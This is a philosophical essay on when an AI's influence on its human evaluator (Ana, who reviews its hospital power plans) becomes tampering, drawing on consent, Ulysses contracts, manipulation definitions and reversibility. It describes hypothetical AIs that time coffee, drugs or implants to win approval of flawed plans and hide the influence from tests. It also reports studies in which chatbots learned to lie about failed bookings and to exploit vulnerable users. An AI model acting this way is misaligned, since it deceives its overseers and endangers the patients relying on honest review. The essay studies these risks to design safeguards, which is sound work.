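The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always judge such changes in advance. Her 2014 book described transformative experiences, which Villiger explains in *Transformative Experience* as those that teach us something we could not have learned without them and radically change our point of view. Paul (2019) gives the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. You can only know what it's like to be one by becoming one, so it is hard to see how you could compare the two lives beforehand. She also questions whether you should make an irreversible choice on the testimony of others.

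An implant that removed Ana's fear might transform her, though a cup of coffee wouldn't. She could ask patients who have the implant whether they are glad they got it, but their answers would reflect the values they have held since getting it. Ana, who is still cautious, wants to know whether she should come to share those values.

Some philosophers think consent can be valid despite this kind of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. One is that it is enough to give people a fair opportunity to decide. The other is that their consent is valid if they know how little they understand and prefer to go ahead. Even if one of these replies shows that a surgeon has permission to operate on Ana, it doesn't make her agreement good evidence that the implant will improve her judgement.

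Agnes Callard gives a more hopeful account in *Aspiration*. She argues that people usually grow into new values gradually. As Thomason explains in a review of the book, prospective parents imagine having children, spend time with other people's and try to learn what being a parent is like. Their decision to have a child is one part of a longer process. Callard thinks they act on proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of something whose value they hope to understand better later. A student may take a music class, for example, because she suspects there is more in the music than she can yet hear.

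*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, finds this theory more baffling than enlightening. It objects that a proleptic reason combines an ordinary reason the student has with an aspirational one she lacks, and that Callard leaves out people who simply deepen an existing interest. Even if the theory of reasons fails, the observation that people often change gradually may still be right.

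That observation fits Ana's course on power systems well. She can begin with a vague sense that experienced engineers notice something she misses, and ask at each stage whether their caution makes sense to her. It applies much less well to an implant that changes her mood overnight. But cults also lead recruits in by stages, and gradual change protects Ana less if the AI chooses the teachers, the examples and the value she first glimpses.

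### Being glad afterwards

If Ana can't judge a change beforehand, we could ask whether she endorses it once she has lived with it. Economists and lawyers use a test like this for nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) explains that the goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it.

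The test goes wrong when the nudge changes how the person judges it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines being firmly opposed to adopting a child until the government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, and within months he loves the child so much that he is glad the government did it, even after he learns how, so the nudge passes the test. An implant that stopped Ana worrying could likewise stop her worrying about the implant. Her gratitude would then be one of the implant's effects, so it would not be independent support for the implant.

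Asking Ana which preferences she wants to have doesn't help much. Pettigrew points out that these second-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that people may be happy with either outcome of a transformative choice. Ana might be glad she had therapy if she has it and glad she kept her caution if she doesn't, in which case we can't use her endorsement to decide whether she should have therapy.

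Asking both before and after would rule out the government's campaign, since Pettigrew objected to adopting at the start. But he shows that even this stricter test can fail. In one of his examples, someone values two possible lives as follows:

| When the person is asked | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The person prefers being a parent at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes. But if they adopt, they will value their life at only 12, whereas they would have kept valuing the child-free life at 120.

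In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing for the group by taking a weighted average of their values. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying child-free scores 120, so the nudge fails.

The same method can also favour a change that the present self opposes. Suppose someone values a child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but would value being a parent at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and staying child-free scores 12. Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge this person towards adoption, provided that the weights are the person's own and that the averages still favour adoption afterwards.

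This is risky if the influencer can control how satisfied the future self will be. In the second example, adoption wins if the future self has more than one thirtieth of the weight. If the change made the future self ten times as enthusiastic, about a third of one per cent would be enough. An AI that could make Ana's future self ecstatic could therefore make adoption win even if Ana now gave that self very little weight. Pettigrew does allow the present self to ignore a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, and Ana might think that applies to a cheerful engineer who no longer cares about blackouts. But his method is designed to find the best choice for the person, and a change could be good for Ana by that standard and still make her worse at reviewing plans.

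### An idealised Ana

Doctors sometimes justify treating an unconscious patient by saying that she would have consented if she could. An AI could also rely on this kind of hypothetical consent, by estimating what Ana would say if she were rested, well informed and had time to think. Christiano's Arthur does something similar when he predicts how Hugh would rate an action after thinking about it for a few hours at his desk.

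Thaler and Sunstein's test also relies on an idealised person. As Pettigrew interprets the test, this person has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and reasoning power, and no irrational ways of thinking. Nobody can consult her, so someone has to specify what she is like. In Pettigrew's example, a saver pays £140 a month into a pension and doesn't want to pay £200, because she cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. If this preference is irrational, her idealised self lacks it and welcomes a nudge to save more, but if it's reasonable, her idealised self shares it and objects to the nudge.

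Ana's fear of blame raises the same question. If we treat the fear as a bias, the idealised Ana doesn't have it and will probably approve of therapy that removes it from the real Ana. If we treat it as sensible caution in a job where mistakes can kill people, the idealised Ana keeps it and may refuse. Our choice of what to idealise away therefore largely determines whether she would consent.

Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the nudged person's own view of what is rational. This rule is useful if Ana has a view about her fear. If she has never thought about it, he would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence of what she would conclude if she did. Otherwise the influencer would be choosing her ends for her, and he objects to this especially when the influencer is a government or another actor with great power over her life. An AI that chooses much of what Ana reads could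 be such an actor. It could also just ask her what she thinks and give her time to answer, which is simpler than predicting what she would decide.

### Binding a later self

If a change may corrupt Ana's later endorsement of it, she could decide in advance to overrule that endorsement. Some psychiatric patients do something similar with self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that patients use them to consent to involuntary treatment in a future crisis and can't revoke them during that crisis.

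Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, mostly because illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 who rejected them, 40% thought their judgement when unwell was still valid. Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity mailing list used for the survey completed it, so support among patients generally could be quite different.

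Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, with safeguards that Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) describe in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. Someone must check the patient's capacity when she writes the directive. She must state when it takes effect, what care she wants and how long it may last. Before doctors can treat her against her will, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. Patients rarely complete such directives, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

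A person can agree in advance to be medicated secretly, so secrecy alone doesn't prove a lack of consent. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* mentions a writer, Singh, who would readily sign a directive permitting doctors to medicate him covertly if he needed it. His case differs from the AI's drugging of Ana because he would have agreed to the secrecy beforehand.

It is less clear that the earlier self's wishes should always take priority. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that the contracts usually take effect while the patient is probably still legally competent, which makes her refusal harder to dismiss. *The problem of value change* uses the example of Margo, a cheerful woman with advanced dementia. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if she had earlier said she wouldn't want them to prolong her life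 in that condition.

Brain implants can create the same conflict. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses Patient R, whose implant predicted her seizures. When she had to give it up against her will, she felt she had lost part of herself. Zhao and Lin argue that if a device has become part of how someone acts and experiences herself, her earlier consent to its removal shouldn't settle whether to remove it. People with bipolar disorder often recover and return to the values behind their directives, which gives those directives an authority that is harder to claim for the earlier decisions of Margo or Patient R.

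An evaluator's directive could be much less intrusive than forced treatment. Before she has therapy, Ana could direct a colleague to review her approvals, even if she objects, if she starts approving more than 20% of a set of test plans she now considers flawed. The directive would also decide in advance whose labels to use. Someone independent of the AI would have to run the test, much as Dutch law requires a judge, and Ana would have to write the directive before the AI could influence its terms.

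But a directive can preserve mistakes. If Ana learned from her course that some of the test plans had been sound all along, her approval of them would be an improvement, but it would count as a warning under the directive. Pettigrew raises a similar objection to theories that require people to stick to their earlier plans, asking why the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control. A colleague's review is a reasonable compromise because it delays Ana's new judgement without automatically overruling it.

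### Consenting for the patients

In medical ethics, a person consents to what someone else does to her. By that standard, Ana can agree to take the euphoriant from the earlier example, which led her to approve flawed plans almost as often as sound ones. Suppose she knows about this effect, nobody pressures her, and she takes it before a review because she wants a pleasant afternoon. She can't complain that the AI wronged her by offering it. But her approval no longer shows that a plan is sound, and the patients whose ventilators depend on the power supply never agreed to a less reliable review.

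Ana's consent waives only her own complaint about an influence, not the complaints of the people who rely on her judgement. An influence she hasn't consented to can also improve her judgement. If the AI dims the lights in the evening without asking, Ana may resent it, but she sleeps well and becomes a better evaluator. An influence on an evaluator therefore has to respect what the AI owes her and leave her judgement able to protect the people who rely on it.

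The hospital could hardly ask every patient for consent, and few patients could judge how a drug affects an engineer's reviews. Medical researchers have a similar problem with anonymised health records. Few patients can tell whether their data are secure, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that legal and technical safeguards may protect them better than individual consent. The hospital could likewise forbid its engineers to review plans while intoxicated, much as the law imposes duties on jurors and other office-holders.

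The patients might all consent, deciding that Ana deserves her pleasant afternoon and accepting the risk. Perhaps nobody would then be wronged, but her signature on the generator plan would still give them almost no evidence about whether the batteries will last the night.

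## Does it matter who starts the change, and for what purpose?

Consent depends on the person who changes, but we could instead look at whoever causes the change. A friend who makes Ana coffee because she looks exhausted seems to be doing something different from a salesman who makes it so she'll be easier to persuade, even if she accepts both cups and they taste the same.

### One cup of coffee, four ways

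Suppose that Ana is tired, has the AI's generator plan to review, and drinks a cup of coffee first. The coffee could reach her desk in four ways:

1. She fetches it herself.
2. She asks the AI to order it, and the AI does.
3. The AI suggests coffee because it has noticed that she is tired.
4. The AI suggests coffee because it predicts that she will then approve its plan.

The caffeine affects Ana the same way in every version. In the second, the AI is one of the causes, but it only carries out a choice she has already made. In the third, the AI picks the moment and gives her the idea. She might otherwise have gone for a walk or put off the review until morning. She can still refuse, though, and we would call a colleague who made the same suggestion considerate. The fourth version differs from the third only in the AI's reason for making the suggestion, which Ana can't observe. The AI may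 use the same words, and she is just as free to say no.

The AI's reason for suggesting this one cup of coffee seems unlikely to make Ana a worse evaluator, but it matters because it determines what the AI does on other days. An AI that responds to her tiredness will suggest coffee whenever she is tired, even if being more alert will lead her to find a fault in its plan, while one that acts to get her approval will suggest it only when it expects coffee to make approval more likely.

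To see how much this could matter, suppose Ana approves 60% of sound plans and 50% of flawed ones when she is tired, and coffee changes these figures to 75% and 30%. Over a year, she reviews 100 sound plans and 100 flawed ones while tired. The AI can correctly identify the sound plans, and Ana drinks coffee only when the AI suggests it.

| When the AI suggests coffee | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | All approvals | Mistakes |
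|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
| Whenever Ana is tired | 75 | 30 | 105 | 55 |
| Only when its plan is sound | 75 | 50 | 125 | 75 |

The approval-seeking AI in the last row gets the most approvals, and it gets 20 more flawed plans past Ana than the considerate AI does. Yet every cup it offered made her a better judge of the plan in front of her, and she made fewer mistakes than she would have made with no coffee at all. So whether it tampered with her depends on the baseline. Compared with a year without coffee, it helped. Compared with a year of coffee whenever she was tired, it left her tired exactly when her alertness would have cost it an approval. Nobody could detect this from a single cup, but someone who compared the coffee orders with the plans might. (If Ana worked out the pattern, she could approve a plan whenever the AI offered her coffee, and she would always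 be right.)

### Three people who come to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that withholds Ana's coffee before she reviews flawed plans does a similar kind of harm by preventing a change, although coffee affects her alertness more than her values.

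Ammann judges whether a change is legitimate by how it comes about, and a legitimate change need not be a good one. She takes the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Her focus on procedure makes sense, because a change in someone's values, like Ana's after the antidepressants, also changes the standard by which they would judge the result.

Ammann illustrates the theory with three people who all end up loving jazz:

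- Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and slowly comes to love the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz. It uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it too.
- Finley has no particular feelings about jazz. A recommender system, the software that chooses what a platform shows each user next, leads Finley to watch a lot of videos about the joys of jazz. Within weeks Finley is obsessed, reading books about it and going to concerts.

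Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable, although the two now love the same music. She explains the difference by self-determination and the ability to correct course. Daniel undertook the change himself, as an aspiring music student might, and could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and undermined her ability to steer what followed.

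Finley's case is less clear. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz. The company's financial interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes, and a platform that encourages compulsive viewing makes it harder to stop. Ammann concludes that we need to consider more than self-determination. She presents her account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. Those should be hard tests, since six-year-olds don't choose to learn to read and can't drop out of school.

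One reader objected that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop halfway, just as it can be sensible to cross a hanging bridge where stopping would be dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of this and admitted her criterion would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had a way to back out. She accepts this limitation because she thinks giving up on legitimacy could lead to something much worse.

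All four coffees seem to pass Ammann's test, because Ana decides each time whether to drink and can put the cup down. But she can't correct for a purpose she doesn't know about. If she knew that the AI offered coffee only before certain reviews, she could make her own coffee before the other reviews.

### When the user starts it

Records of chatbot use give reason to doubt that a change is safe whenever the person who undergoes it also starts it, although Daniel's case might suggest that it is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in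 0.076% of conversations.

In the worrying conversations, users had usually asked for the response they got, such as a judgment on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, or the exact wording of a text message. When Claude acted as a moral judge, nearly all users had actively sought its verdict, and few pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages drafted by the AI regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

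A rule that allowed any change the user started would allow most of these. Sharma and colleagues don't object to deference as such, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. But an evaluator's job leaves less room for it. Ana might ask the AI whether its own plan is any good, find the answers helpful, and eventually approve whatever it recommends. She would have started every step herself, but the hospital would no longer have an independent check.

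### What belongs to whom

The influencer's identity can also matter if we ask what each party has a right to control. Bublitz and Merkel point out that people may paint their houses or design their shops however they like, even though this deliberately affects visitors' minds. People normally have no such right to secretly spray a visitor with oxytocin. On this view, everyone has a proper sphere of influence, which includes the walls of their own house but excludes other people's brain chemistry.

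This seems to explain why Calming Spray, the gas that makes prisoners less aggressive, is worse than Calming Walls, the green paint with the same effect. The prison superintendent is in charge of the corridors but not the prisoners' brains. Douglas argues that the explanation fails, because it has to rest on either the prisoners' bodies or their minds.

Douglas wanted to know what is wrong with the spray's effect on the prisoners' minds. One plausible explanation is that the superintendent oversteps because the prisoners own their bodies, but that only shows that the spray interferes with their bodies.

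Suppose instead that she oversteps because of that mental effect. She is clearly allowed to affect prisoners' minds in some ways, for example by truthfully telling a man that he will be released tomorrow. She is also allowed to make prisoners less aggressive, for instance by running a class. So the problem must be how the spray works. But the most promising explanations, such as that it bypasses reason, would apply to anyone who used the spray. If one of them is right, we can object to the spray directly, without the idea of a proper sphere.

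The second half of this argument is less convincing for evaluators, because the influencer's role matters in their case. The hospital's facilities manager may choose the lamp in Ana's office, and her boss may move her reviews to the morning. If the AI made the same choices for her reviews of its own plans, the hospital would have reason to worry, because the AI has a stake in the verdict. The lamp and the timetable could be identical in both cases, so their effect on Ana can't fully explain the difference.

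But once we explain the limit by the AI's stake in the outcome, property adds little to the explanation. The idea of a proper sphere also gives the wrong answer about the photograph of a quiet ward at the top of the AI's plan. It seems to leave the AI as free to decorate its own plan as a shopkeeper is to decorate a shop.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The AI's stake in the verdict is one of several factors to consider. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

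An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the AI's actions to the things they affect and from there to its reward. If a path runs from the AI's suggestion through Ana's alertness to the AI's reward, the AI has an incentive to control her alertness. Some designers try to remove such paths.

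The diagram doesn't show the AI's reasons. If training rewards approval and coffee makes approval more likely, the AI has the same incentive in the third coffee as in the fourth. An AI might fail to act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover that coffee works. It could also manipulate people without any incentive, for example by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

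We need something like intent to separate the two coffees. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system is conscious. One of them, Ashton, has proposed a definition modelled on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

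The fourth coffee meets all of these conditions, but the third might too. An AI that suggests coffee because Ana is tired may also foresee that coffee will make her more likely to approve, which benefits the AI. A better test, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. We could try the AI on a version of Ana who becomes stricter after coffee. If it stops suggesting coffee when she looks tired, it was probably suggesting it to get her approval.

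Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. On this view, only people who don't know about an influence can be manipulated by it. Ana knows what is in the cup and roughly what it will do, but in the fourth version she doesn't know why the AI offered it. Carroll and colleagues think some covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they can't say in general which kinds of ignorance count.

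The last feature is harm, which someone has to measure against a baseline. The person's state before the influence is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. Software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, for example, is useless unless it changes what the student believes. Any other baseline requires judging which changes are good, and people will disagree about that, especially in politics.

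### Manipulation that nobody planned

Carroll and colleagues worried that an AI might learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it to. A year later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this happening in simulation. The researchers trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

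The chatbot learned to manipulate users without anyone telling it to. It produced varied replies, and training made the well-rated ones more likely, so manipulative replies that earned high ratings became common. This process doesn't require the chatbot to start with a plan, or even with any representation of the user's weaknesses. The learned behaviour could still be precise. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly.

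Williams and colleagues also let the trained models write out their reasoning in private. Some of it looked strategic, but mostly the models justified whatever training had rewarded. This makes it harder to identify an AI's purpose by reading its reasoning. An AI could suggest coffee because such suggestions had earned approval in training, and sincerely explain, as far as that word applies, that Ana looked tired. The simulated users' ratings were unusually easy to exploit, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can arise but is weak evidence of how often it does.

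It can be hard to tell why an AI gives advice, because the words can be the same whether its purpose is kind, selfish or absent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people on Reddit said Claude had told them to get some rest, in one user's case often at about 8:30 in the morning. Some guessed that Anthropic wanted to protect their wellbeing, others that it wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez found both explanations unlikely, and an Anthropic employee called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Outside experts suggested that Claude might be repeating a phrase from its training data or wrapping up a conversation that had grown too long for it.

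### Purpose as the boundary

Several recent definitions of manipulation rely on purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that manipulation is commonly viewed as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and lists distinguishing it from legitimate influence as an open problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates stated aims, such as helping or informing, from hidden ones, such as selling the user something more expensive. It also distinguishes influence that benefits the user from influence that serves some competing interest.

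An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some support for looking at hidden aims as well as methods. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation by its method, as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. In studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they gave a language model a secret goal, such as winning someone over to a policy. They told one version to use manipulative tactics like guilt and false urgency, while they gave the other no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone.

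In the policy conversations, the first version used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed people's beliefs more than one-sided information cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Explicit manipulation had a larger effect on some measures in conversations about money and health. On policy, though, a model with a hidden goal could apparently change beliefs while using few of these tactics, so a rule banning only the tactics would have left most of its influence in place.

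Purpose also separates the third coffee from the fourth, which none of the earlier criteria did. But judging influence by its purpose would rule out too much. Suppose the AI tells Ana that the batteries passed a four-hour test, and does so only because it predicts that she will then approve the plan. The claim is true and relevant, and she can check it. It is as good a reason to approve the plan as if a disinterested colleague had told her. Scientists and engineers also argue for conclusions they badly want others to accept, and we would lose a lot of useful information if we ignored them all.

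Ana does have a reason to care about the AI's purpose, because it affects what she isn't told. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you from boarding a plane by telling you, truthfully, about recent crashes. An AI that seeks only approval would report a passed test and leave out a failed one. If Ana knows this, she can treat its silence as a bad sign and ask for the full test log. It would therefore help to require the AI to disclose its aim or to report every result. Either rule would still allow it to tell her the truth for a selfish reason.

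A rule about purpose also permits too much, because it allows harm that an AI causes as a side effect. Suppose the AI starts leaving wiring diagrams out of its reports to save computing power. Ana now seldom reads one, and after a year she misses faults she used to spot. The AI had no aim involving her, but the patients are no safer than if it had set out to weaken her skills.

We could widen the rule by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite. She argues that someone can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how. The wider rule would cover an AI that kept cutting the diagrams when it could see Ana's reviews getting worse, but not one that had no way of knowing, even though Ana would miss the same faults in both cases.

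## Does it matter whether the change can be undone?

Ana can't see an AI's purpose, and an AI can weaken her judgement without intending to. It seems easier to check whether the change can be undone. Coffee wears off by the evening, so perhaps it hardly matters who suggested it, but a change that can't be undone deserves more suspicion.

People can mean at least three things when they call a change like this reversible:

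- Her body or mind returns to its earlier state, as when caffeine wears off.
- Someone can revisit the decisions she made in the meantime, for example by withdrawing an approval.
- She would still want to go back after she had changed.

In *No going back?* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Pugh adds that a state can end without anyone being able to end it. A cold goes away, but the patient has little control over when. Pugh reserves the term "full-blooded" reversibility for changes that someone can control. Similarly, Ana can't switch off the effects of coffee when she wants a nap, but she could switch off an implant if she had the controls.

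### Therapy and the off switch

The seven influences don't always get harder to undo as they go from argument to brain implants, as we might expect if permanence were a sign of tampering. In his comment on Focquaert and Schermer, Bublitz pointed out that a brain stimulator can be switched off or set to a different voltage within minutes, while nobody can undo a course of psychotherapy, which may also have changed many other things about the patient.

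There is some evidence that therapy has lasting effects. *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* describes three studies of patients who came off antidepressants, some with extra psychological treatment and some without. In one of them, 25% of those who had cognitive behavioural therapy relapsed, compared with 80% of the others. The other two studies found no significant difference.

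Argument and education are also hard to undo when they succeed. Most of the effect of AI persuasion faded within ten months, but the listeners couldn't choose to make it fade sooner. If someone convinces Ana by telling her that the batteries passed a test, a better argument may change her mind back, but she will still know about the test. And once she has learned to read wiring diagrams in a course, she can't go back to seeing them as a tangle of lines. The effects of sleep and caffeine, which are in the middle of the list, wear off within about a day.

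### Stopping an antidepressant

Antidepressants are harder to classify, because stopping the drug doesn't simply return people to how they were before they started it. University of Bristol's *Staying on long-term antidepressants reduces risk of relapse* describes a trial of 478 long-term users who felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued, while the other half reduced their dose over up to two months and then took a placebo. Over the next year, 56% of those who stopped had a new episode of depression, compared with 39% of those who continued. Stopping therefore seems to have caused a relapse in about one person in six.

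People can also have withdrawal symptoms that they didn't have before they took the drug. In *Results from largest review of its kind on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms*, Rey reports reassuring findings from a review of 50 trials by Kalfas, Jauhar and colleagues. People who stopped taking antidepressants had about one more symptom, from a list of 43, than people who continued or took a placebo, and the threshold for a clinically important problem is four. But 38 of the trials followed people for two weeks at most, which is too short to detect lasting changes.

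Rennwald and Hengartner (2025), in *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, searched for studies of withdrawal lasting at least six weeks and found only seven, most of them weak. Their best evidence comes from the same trial of 478 people. After 39 weeks, those who had stopped antidepressants still reported an average of 1.7 withdrawal symptoms, compared with 0.8 among those who had continued. Withdrawal and returning depression can look alike, so the trial may have counted some cases of one as the other.

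Researchers also disagree about how common withdrawal is. *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, a reanalysis by Moncrieff and co-authors, disputes an earlier estimate by Henssler and colleagues. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, reply that the reanalysis left out 97% of their patients and ignored the placebo results. Those results matter because people also report symptoms after stopping a placebo.

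Restarting an antidepressant may not restore its earlier benefit either. *Loss of responsiveness on reinstatement of antidepressants after treatment interruption* includes a study in which 26% of 58 people who restarted duloxetine didn't respond to it, though some might have stopped responding even without the interruption.

All these findings concern symptoms and relapses, so they don't show whether Ana would go back to her old standard after stopping an antidepressant that had made her weigh harm more heavily.

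### When the battery runs out

Doctors have learned partly by accident what remains after brain stimulation stops, because some patients' batteries ran out. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who went away for a four-day weekend without his charger. All his symptoms, including severe depression and suicidal thoughts, returned over about 24 hours.

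In *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues (2021) deliberately switched off deep brain stimulation in 12 patients with a disorder that makes muscles contract involuntarily, mainly in the neck. With stimulation, the patients' symptoms were 67% milder than before surgery. The improvement shrank to 27% soon after the stimulation stopped and to 4% two days later.

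Other patients stayed better after stimulation stopped. Maatoug, Valero-Cabré and colleagues (2020), in *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient*, treated a man whose symptom score fell from 22 to 3 on a 40-point scale. They then found that his stimulator's battery had run out at some unknown earlier date. They didn't replace it, and a year later he scored 7. His lasting recovery might have been due to a placebo effect, tiny injuries from the surgery, spontaneous recovery or a lasting effect of the brief stimulation. Wolf, Blahak and colleagues (2021), in *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia*, describe a young man whose movement stayed modestly better for about four years after more than six years of stimulation ended. They suspect the current had reorganised his brain. Two case reports can't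 show how often such effects last.

Switching the current back on doesn't always restore the treated state quickly. *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* mentions a patient whose depression returned abruptly when the battery ran out. Doctors replaced it a few weeks later, but the patient needed several months to recover fully.

The operation itself also has permanent effects. Richter (2026) notes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that a patient may be able to turn a device off but can't easily reverse the surgery. Critics whom Pugh answers add that inserting electrodes can damage brain tissue. Pugh replies that some permanent effects matter more than others, as a scar from minor surgery matters less than the loss of a limb. For an evaluator, the importance of a lasting effect depends on whether it affects her judgement. A little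 scar tissue may make no difference to Ana's reviews, but a lasting indifference to blackouts would.

### A four-hour drug and a scrapped generator

Suppose that at noon Ana takes the euphoriant from the earlier example, which led her to approve 92% of flawed plans. At two she approves the AI's plan for the power supply, and at three a contractor acting on her approval takes away the two diesel generators and scraps them. By four the drug has worn off completely and Ana is exactly as she was that morning, but the generators can't be recovered.

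The hospital could have prevented this by making her approvals take effect only after she confirmed them the next day. Suppose 50 flawed plans reach her on afternoons like this one over a year, and she approves 46 of them. If her approvals take effect at once, all 46 go ahead. If she first reviews them again after a good night's sleep, when she approves only 20% of flawed plans, about nine go ahead. This assumes she judges each plan afresh. If she trusts her earlier decisions and withdraws only half as many approvals, about 28 go ahead.

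The delay works because the drug has worn off by the time Ana looks again. If an implant had made her permanently indifferent to blackouts, she would probably approve the same plans even after a month to reconsider, so somebody else would have to review them.

### Would she want to go back?

An off switch is of little use if the only person who can press it doesn't want to. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of Paul's 2014 book, your friends have all become vampires and tell you, "I'd never go back, even if I could." Their enthusiasm, like Ana's gratitude for an implant, may come from the change itself.

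People can also become content with a change because it is permanent. In *Sour grapes* (2016), Jon Elster argues that people tend to adjust what they want to what they can have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Ana can't go back, her lack of interest in going back may only mean that she has adjusted to her situation.

Pugh thinks that control over a change helps with this problem, because a patient can find out what the new state is like without committing to it permanently. The Dutch patient whose stimulator made him manic had already experienced both mania and immobility when he chose to turn the current back on. But he couldn't regain movement without the mania. As Bublitz notes, a person may have to accept or reject all of an intervention's effects together.

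An evaluator like Ana could have an implant that switches off once a month, so that she, like the Dutch patient, can decide without its influence whether to continue. Neither the AI nor Ana in her altered state should be able to cancel the break. If some effects lasted after the current stopped, the break wouldn't return her to the state in which she first agreed to the implant.

### Why reading would fail the test

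Reversibility is more useful as a safeguard than as a criterion for tampering. Each criterion so far allows some harmful influences or forbids some useful ones, so the hospital should expect to make mistakes. If it wrongly allows a change that lasts an afternoon, it can repeat that afternoon's reviews, but if the change is permanent, it may lose Ana as an evaluator. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before allowing a lasting change to Ana, and a second review before she approves anything that nobody can undo.

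But a rule that allowed every change that wears off would allow the AI to drug Ana whenever she had plans to review. With 200 four-hour doses a year, she would be drugged for 800 hours of reviewing. If the hospital tested her judgement only on mornings when she was sober, it would find nothing wrong, whereas a permanent change would show up in the tests. An AI that controlled her implant could likewise use the ease of reversing the change to hide it, by turning up the current when its plans arrived and turning it down afterwards.

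A ban on irreversible changes would also forbid teaching children to read. Literate adults can't look at a familiar word and see only shapes, and what they read keeps changing their beliefs and values for the rest of their lives. Like Paul's vampires, hardly any would want to go back. But literacy also lets them look up the case against whatever their teachers told them, so they can correct the people who changed them.

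### An AI that keeps Ana as she is

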